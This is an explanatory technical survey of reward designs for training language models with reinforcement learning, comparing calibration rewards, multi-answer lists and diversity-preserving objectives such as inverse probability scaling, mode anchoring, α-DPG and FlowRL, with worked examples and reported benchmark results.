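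Those shares do not give the highest average reward. A model stating 60/30/10 receives 0 on average, while one stating 46.7/31.7/21.7 would receive about 0.03. Training stops at 60/30/10 because the software treats the subtracted probability as a constant when it computes the update. If it also accounted for how the update changes that probability, training would move toward the flatter distribution.

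GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the method. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two options, and the first is correct. Sampling the first earns +0.1 and sampling the second earns −0.1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives these rewards the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so training rewards accuracy again.

### What the subtraction does in practice

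*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) tests this reward, without the division, on a small typed decision model. The model first had 200 steps of ordinary supervised training with a loss that combined the log and Brier scores. One version then continued that training, while the other sampled 32 answers per question and learned only from the rewards. The test contained 10,027 decisions from 59 sources.

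Sampled rewards and supervised training gave almost the same accuracy, 71.7% and 72.0%. Calibration error was lower with sampled rewards, 0.076 against 0.093, and was lower in all three pairs of runs. But when the text lacked the evidence needed to answer, the reward-trained model gave a definite answer 21.6% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the supervised model. A simpler change improved calibration more. The model passes its input through the same layers eight times, and averaging the probabilities from the eight passes cut the supervised model's calibration error to 0.044.

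Gan and colleagues did not train a version with a plain accuracy reward, so their experiment can't show how much the subtraction itself helped. Other results for sampled rewards are less favourable. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that they did not improve calibration and recommends computing the gradient exactly. Deka tested a related recipe that adds random noise to the model's logits and rewards the resulting probabilities with proper scores. Accuracy was 2.5 to 3.0 points lower than with training on the log score. The cause was again probably how the recipe rescaled its rewards, which made the noisy part of the update 3.6 to 15 times larger. A corrected version recovered most of the lost accuracy.

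If the correct option is known, the model doesn't need to sample. Antunes and colleagues point out that applying the scoring rule directly reaches the same optimum without the random variation, and they train their own model that way. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) likewise trains on a mixture of the log and Brier scores. Sampling is useful when feedback covers only the chosen option. For example, an office that sends a document to one department learns whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the office doesn't learn which one was.

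The Brier reward is also slow to restore rare options. In a softmax model with one logit per option, its gradient for option a contains a factor of p_a, as the accuracy gradient does. Suppose C has fallen to 0.1% although its true share is 10%, and A and B divide the rest two to one. C's logit then rises at about 0.00015 per unit of time under the Brier reward, compared with 0.099 under the log loss. Training with the Brier reward would stop at the right distribution, but it could take a very long time to bring back an answer that earlier training had nearly eliminated. Starting with supervised training, as Gan and colleagues did, reduces that risk.

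### One label per question

The derivation assumes that the labels for the same question average out to 60/30/10, but each patient supplies only one label. The Brier loss for a single patient with condition B is lowest when the model states 0/100/0. The model learns the shares only because it has to give the same probabilities to a hundred patients with identical notes.

Most real questions are not repeated like this, so a model has to pool similar questions. If there are only a few, a rare answer may not appear among them. For example, there is a 35% chance that none of ten similar patients has C. If every question is worded differently and training goes over the data many times, the model can also lower its loss by memorising each label and stating it with 100% confidence.

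Having several labels for each question helps. For items labelled by a crowd of annotators, Gan and colleagues replaced the 1 or 0 in the reward with the share of annotators who chose the sampled option. For the pair of responses with a 40/35/25 split between A, B and "tie", training on this reward would stop with "tie" at 25%.

### Listing several answers

A typed decision model needs its options in advance, which is impractical for open questions. *Escaping the Mode* (Puri and colleagues, 2026 conference paper) presents Multi-Answer RL, in which the model generates the options itself. It reasons once, then lists K different answers. The reward is the number of listed answers that are correct, and a separate format reward discourages repeats.

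A second version also requires a confidence for each of the K answers and subtracts the average squared error of those confidences. For the patient, the list "A 60%, B 30%, C 10%" has an expected reward of 1 − 0.18, or 0.82. Replacing C with an answer known to be wrong, stated at 0%, would lower it to 0.75. Because the reward adds up the correct answers but averages the squared errors, each correct answer has K times the weight of each squared error. This satisfies Che and colleagues' condition whenever K is at least 2.

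Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on medical diagnosis, HotPotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks. A diagnosis case can have several accepted answers and a programming task allows many different working programs, but each HotPotQA question has only one accepted answer. The table shows the average number of correct answers per set of three, then the share of cases in which a single answer was right. That answer is the first in a list, or one picked at random from separate samples.

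| Training and output | Diagnosis | HotPotQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward, three samples | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.98 / 0.29 |
| Accuracy reward, asked for a list | 0.67 / 0.42 | 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.35 |
| List reward | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.19 | 1.35 / 0.49 |
| List reward with confidences | 0.77 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.19 | 1.38 / 0.48 |

In diagnosis, the list reward raised the number of correct answers from 0.62 to 0.79, but the single-answer figure fell from 0.50 to 0.42, so a user who reads only the first diagnosis is worse off. The drop may come more from the list format than from the training, because the accuracy-trained model dropped to the same 0.42 when the researchers just asked it for a list. The reward also doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put the best one first.

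Programming improved on both measures. However, Qwen3-8B got the first program right 34% of the time before any training when asked for a list, so the accuracy reward had done little for this task, which makes the comparison less convincing. The HotPotQA figures contain some error, since a set of three samples cannot have fewer correct answers on average than one sample picked from it.

The lists were more varied than an equal number of separate samples and used fewer tokens. Ten lists of three contained about eight different answers on average, while thirty separate samples from the accuracy-trained model contained about four. Three diagnoses took 677 tokens in one list and 1,191 in separate samples.

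The programs were less varied than the counts suggest, because the researchers treated two programs as different if their syntax trees differed. By this measure, the lists contained nearly three different programs on average. In one of their examples, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the three listed programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in whether they first store the text in variables. The third counts the digits by repeated division. By comparison, all three samples from the accuracy-trained model used the text method.

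### How long the list has to be

The list length K limits which rare answers can appear. With K = 2, the model would list A and B for every patient and never C. With K = 3, it would also list C, but not a fourth condition with a 5% chance. When Puri and colleagues trained separate models on the diagnosis task with K from 2 to 5, the number of correct answers per list rose with each increase in K.

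If a list is longer than the number of plausible answers, some of its answers must be poor, and the model needs to give those low confidence. Its confidences were well calibrated in diagnosis, where the calibration error for the first answer was 0.01. On HotPotQA the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and one confidence. The model that gave lists tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though fewer than 30% of the lists included the right answer. A lower total would have increased the reward, but the model seldom tried one during training and so never learned to use one.

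Another approach lets the model choose how many answers to give and grades the whole set. *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions with one or more correct options. The exact set of correct options earns 1, an incomplete set with no wrong options earns −0.5, and anything else earns −1.

This reward can still suppress a correct answer. Suppose A is certainly correct and B is correct with probability v. Giving both has an expected reward of 2v − 1, while giving only A has an expected reward of 1 − 1.5v. Including B is better only when v is above 57%, so the best policy leaves B out even when it has a 50% chance of being correct. With Puri and colleagues' reward, by contrast, adding an unlikely answer does not lower the reward if there is a free place in the list.

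After training on this reward with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact set for 82.2% of questions about everyday events, compared with 71.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues raised this to 89.2% by changing how GRPO weights its samples and adding a reward for good reasoning. All the reinforcement-learning versions used the same correctness reward, so the further gain came from those changes rather than from grading sets.

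### Whether the stated numbers guide anything

All these rewards evaluate what the model states, but a user or another program still has to act on it. If hospital software reads only the most probable option, a model that states 60/30/10 has the same effect as one that always answers A.

In Antunes and colleagues' tests, the uncommon answer "None of these" was correct for 146 of 627 questions. Their model, trained with proper scoring rules, gave that option a probability of at least 50% in only a quarter of those cases. But when a question where the option was correct was paired with one where it was wrong, the model gave the option a higher probability on the first question 79% of the time. A threshold below 50% would have caught more of the 146 but also produced more false alarms.

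A language model's stated confidence may also track how firmly it has committed to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct, according to evidence cited by Che and colleagues. Training on real outcomes should weaken the link between confidence and commitment, but RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar question sets suggests that the correction only partly carries over.

An honest report also doesn't change how the model behaves elsewhere. An RLCR model can state 60% confidence in A and still answer A on every try, and its reward doesn't encourage it to mention that a test for C might be worthwhile. To make B and C appear among the answers when a user samples the model repeatedly, a developer has to reward the samples themselves.

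## Rewarding variety across many samples

Several methods change the reward so that a model keeps giving more than one answer when users sample it repeatedly, but they aim for different mixes of answers. In the programming task, the reference model writes the common program 30% of the time, the unusual one 10% and a failing one 60%. Some methods would have the trained model write the two working programs equally often, while others would keep the reference model's 3 to 1 ratio.

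### Paying more for unlikely answers

He, Fried and Welleck reduce the reward for the proofs a model is already likely to write. They rank the G samples for a theorem from most to least probable under the current policy, starting at 0, and a correct proof then earns

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G

With 32 samples, a correct proof earns 0.75 if it is the most probable and 0.99 if it is the least probable. A wrong proof always earns 0. Training skips groups in which every proof is correct, so this "unlikeliness reward" affects training only while the model still fails sometimes. It has no target distribution, and because it uses only the ranking, the bonus for rarity doesn't depend on how much rarer one proof is than another.

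In one pass through 9,600 training theorems, with 32 tries at each, the model proved 7,707 without training, 7,860 with ordinary GRPO, and 8,065 with the best version of the unlikeliness reward. That version also used a stronger KL penalty and two gradient steps per batch. Those two changes without the unlikeliness reward gave 8,008, so the reward itself accounts for only 57 of the 205 theorems gained over ordinary GRPO.

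Sinha and colleagues instead divide the reward by the probability of the answer, which they call inverse probability scaling. In the softmax model, each logit then changes at the rate

r_i − p_i Σ_k r_k

For the two working programs, this is 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 for the common one and 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 for the unusual one. The log ratio between them shrinks at a rate of 0.4, whereas under the accuracy reward it grows at 0.12. The probabilities stop changing when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Here, each working program ends up with a probability of one-half, and the failures with zero. If the unusual program had a reward of only 0.5, the common program would end up with two-thirds and the unusual one with one-third.

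For the hundred patients with identical notes, an answer's average reward equals its share of the labels, so training settles at a 60/30/10 split of answers, which is exact probability matching.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the scaling. The group of eight from the first section has five As, two Bs and one C. If the patient has B, scaling raises the reward for each B from 1 to 4, but each B's advantage after the division is still +1.73. The same happens whenever only one answer can earn a reward, so a developer who wants a 60/30/10 split has to drop the division. When the checker accepts two different programs, the scaling still has an effect after the division because the rarer program earns a larger reward.

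Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles whose valid solutions are all known. Samples from the model trained with this method covered 44% of the solutions to the cause-and-effect puzzles, 90% for the stacked blocks and 61% for the logical formulas. Samples from the model trained with GRPO covered 16%, 32% and 9.5%, respectively.

Their results on designing drug molecules are harder to interpret. On one task, their method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules in 5,000 evaluations, while REINVENT, an established method, found about one. But in the 2025 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, REINVENT found 5,433 on a task with the same name and threshold. That experiment must have allowed more evaluations, but the extra evaluations seem unlikely to explain so large a difference.

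### Cancelling the reference model's preference

With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's 3 to 1 ratio between the two working programs. In the same paper, GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation, which raises the reward for the unusual program by just enough to cancel that ratio. Every answer y whose reward reaches a chosen threshold earns

R(z) + β × (log ref(z) − log ref(y))

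The anchor, z, is the answer in the batch with the highest reference-model probability among those reaching the threshold. The common program is the anchor and earns 1, while the unusual one, with β at 0.04, earns 1 + 0.04 × log 3, or 1.044. The extra 0.044 triples the unusual program's weight in the best policy, which therefore produces the two programs equally often.

The method gives every answer that passes the threshold the same target probability, so with a threshold of 0.8, an answer that scores 0.81 is treated the same as one that scores 0.99. The method also doesn't help the patients with condition A, B or C. Each patient has only one correct answer, which is its own anchor and still earns a reward of 1, so the best policy still answers A almost every time.

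Ordinary training had collapsed in all but one run on the task of picking 1 or 2 at random, but many runs with anchoring gave the two numbers almost equally often. The gains were smaller in open-ended chat. Two versions of the method averaged 4.1 and 4.6 functionally different replies per prompt, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the untrained model, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning was 0.19 for both versions and GRPO, and 0.22 for the untrained model.

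### Keeping the reference model's proportions

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take as their target the reference model restricted to valid answers, which writes the two programs 75% and 25% of the time. They argue that ordinary training approximates this target badly because it heavily penalises failures but hardly penalises leaving out a correct answer. Their method, α-DPG, adjusts that balance with a number α between 0 and 1. A sampled answer earns

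(target probability ÷ policy probability)^(1 − α) − 1

with a cap of 10. A failing program has a target probability of zero and earns −1. Suppose the policy now writes the unusual program only 1% of the time, so the ratio is 25. The program earns 10 at α = 0 (the cap applies), 4 at α = 0.5 and 0.003 at α = 0.999. With α near 1, all correct answers earn practically the same, so the method behaves like an accuracy reward.

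The best policy for the patient example also depends on α. Each patient's target is the correct label, and the policy has to use the same answer probabilities for all hundred patients. Ignoring the cap, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its label share raised to the power 1/(1 − α). These probabilities are 60/30/10 at α = 0 and about 78/20/2 at α = 0.5, and they approach 100/0/0 as α approaches 1.

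Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, describe their method as matching the full reward distribution. Their target is the reference model's probability times exp(15 × normalised reward), where the normalisation is GRPO's. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty of strength 1/15, so equally rewarded answers keep the reference model's proportions. The method minimises

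(log Z + (log policy − log ref)/length − 15 × normalised reward)²

Z is a learned number for each prompt that should make the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by length prevents long answers from causing unstable updates, but it also shifts the target. The loss reaches zero only if training raises the log probability of each correct answer by an amount proportional to its length. The target becomes 60/40 instead of 75/25 if the unusual program is twice as long as the common one, and 83/17 if it is half as long.

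On six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% when trained with *FlowRL*, 43.3% with the older algorithm PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. These scores are for single tries, so they don't measure coverage. On one programming benchmark, *FlowRL* beat GRPO by 4.7 points at pass@1 and 4.0 points at pass@16. GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of *FlowRL*'s solutions nearly twice as high as that of PPO's. But in the tests by Sinha and colleagues, *FlowRL* covered only 13%, 27% and 11% of the valid solutions, about as few as GRPO. The evidence that *FlowRL* improves accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it preserves rare answers.

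Later methods avoid learning Z. *GFlowRL* (2026) estimates Z from the sampled answers because training it alongside a large model was unstable. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators and robots by comparing probabilities only within each sampled group, so it doesn't need Z. As with GRPO, a solution can gain probability only if it appears in the group.

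### Rewarding the best of several samples

A best-of-n objective draws n answers and pays for the best one. For the patient, the policy succeeds if at least one of the n answers is the true condition. If label i is correct with probability q_i, the chance of success is

Σ q_i × (1 − (1 − p_i)^n)

The gain from slightly raising the probability of answer i is proportional to q_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), the chance that i is correct and none of the other n − 1 draws is i. At the optimum, this quantity is the same for every answer the policy gives with nonzero probability, and no higher for any answer it never gives.

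This explains why the best policy for two draws gives two-thirds to A, one-third to B and nothing to C. The quantity is 0.2 for both A (0.6 × 1/3) and B (0.3 × 2/3), but only 0.1 for C. The best policy still leaves out C with three draws, but gives it 11% with four. With five, the best split is about 47% A, 37% B and 17% C. The shares approach one-third each as the number of draws grows.

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) prove a general formula for these shares. They treat each possible label as a separate reward function and regard variety as the sensible response to not knowing which one applies. If only two labels are possible, best-of-two gives exact matching, so a 70/30 question has a 70/30 optimum. With three labels, no value of n gives 60/30/10. C's share is too small with two draws and too large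 with five.

Rewarding the best of n samples preserves variety only if the reward is uncertain. If one checker accepts both programs, a policy that always writes the common one succeeds on every sample and has no incentive to write the other. To preserve both, a developer has to define a separate reward function for each program and pick one at random. If each is equally likely to be picked, the only optimal policy for any n of at least 2 writes each program half the time.

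During training, a sample's credit is how much the best reward in the set would fall without it. If the patient has B and exactly one of five samples answers B, that sample gets a credit of 1. If two samples answer B, neither gets credit.

The researchers tried this on mathematics with four reward functions, each of which accepted correct solutions in a different range of lengths. Ordinary training on the same rewards produced solutions mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. Their method produced solutions in all four ranges, with the same overall pass@k as ordinary training.

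### Different targets for the same question

Suppose a checker accepts answers A, B and C, but 60% of users want A, 30% want B and 10% want C. The reference model answers A 20% of the time, B 70% and C 10%. The table shows the best policy for each goal and the chance that a user gets the answer they want in one, two or five independent samples.

| Goal | A/B/C | One sample | Two samples | Five samples |
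|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 100/0/0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best of two | 67/33/0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| In proportion to reward | 60/30/10 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Best of five | 47/37/17 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Equal weight on valid answers | 33/33/33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Reference model's proportions | 20/70/10 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Inverse probability scaling leads to the proportional policy if the reward for each answer is the share of users who want it, and to the equal policy if all three answers get a reward of 1. Mode anchoring also leads to the equal policy. α-DPG targets the reference model's proportions, and so does *FlowRL*, apart from its length effect.

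"More diverse" can therefore mean different goals. The equal policy is the most varied by any usual measure, but a user who draws five samples is more likely to find the wanted answer with the 60/30/10 policy. The best-of-two policy never gives C. Keeping the reference model's proportions preserves variety, but it also preserves the model's mistaken preference for B, which is harmful here even though such a preference wouldn't matter between two equally good programs.

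### What variety costs

When labels are uncertain, variety always lowers accuracy on a single try, as the first column of the table shows. It doesn't have to when several answers are fully correct, but in practice training doesn't fully reach its target, and the methods that keep more variety also tend to leave more failures.

Kruszewski and colleagues compared several methods in Lean, starting from the same model that He, Fried and Welleck used and testing on 200 theorems.

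| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Unlikeliness reward | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Best-of-n reward | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The run with the highest pass@256 had a pass@1 eight points below GRPO's. Each theorem counts for half a percentage point, so α-DPG at 0.25 proved only three more theorems than GRPO with a strong KL penalty. α-DPG at 0.9 did about as well as the unlikeliness reward. The best-of-n reward barely changed pass@1, probably because a correct proof gets credit only when the other samples in its set fail, which rarely happens on theorems the model can already prove. The unlikeliness and best-of-n runs also used groups of 32 samples per theorem, while the others used 4.

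Methods that estimate an answer's probability from a small group of samples add noise to the reward. In a group of eight, an answer with a probability of 1% is absent 92% of the time and gets no reward. When it appears once, its estimated probability is 12.5%, so scaling the reward by inverse probability gives it 8 instead of 100.

Sinha and colleagues limited such rewards by treating every estimated probability below a floor as equal to the floor. With groups of eight on the cause-and-effect puzzles, raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 increased coverage from 28% to 42%. They say larger groups give better estimates but less stable updates. With a floor of 0.2, coverage was 44% for groups of 16, 26% for groups of 32 and 42% for groups of 64, which is too irregular to show which size best balances the two. Their main result, the 44%, is the best of 15 settings, but all 15 had higher coverage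 than GRPO.

### Faulty checkers and answers that are really the same

A checker may accept a program that doesn't work. Suppose the reference model writes ten such programs, each 0.1% of the time, alongside the two working ones. Training that keeps the reference model's proportions would make the ten faulty programs 2.4% of the output. Training that gives equal weight to every accepted program would make them ten-twelfths, or 83%. The methods that most increase the share of rare correct answers therefore also most increase the share of rare errors that the checker misses. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that variety can preserve undesirable answers if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

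Variety can also protect against faulty graders. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with eight judges per problem, of which six, three or one had the right answer. Treating each judge as a separate reward function gave better results than ordinary training on their combined rewards. But the method can keep the wrong judges' answers. If six judges favour the right answer and two agree on a wrong one, the optimal policy for best-of-two gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, while the policy with the highest average reward never gives it.

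Every method also depends on what counts as a different answer. In the grid experiment, with 35 paths to one end point and 7 to the other, weighting end points equally gives a 50/50 split, while weighting paths equally gives 83/17. Sinha and colleagues count end points, and report that their trained policy still used only a few of the paths to each one. Their scaling would therefore not help preserve a second way of solving a competition problem whose only answer is 117.

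The unlikeliness reward, mode anchoring and α-DPG use the probability of the whole text. They can preserve different proofs of the same theorem, but they also treat two proofs that differ only in a variable's name as different answers. Under mode anchoring, a program the model can write in a hundred slightly different ways would get a hundred times the weight of a program it can write in only one way.

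Kruszewski and colleagues checked whether the proofs differed in more than wording by counting how often they used each proof step and each earlier theorem. The entropy of the proof steps was 2.81 before training, 1.64 after GRPO and 2.65 after α-DPG at 0.25, so α-DPG preserved variety in the steps themselves.
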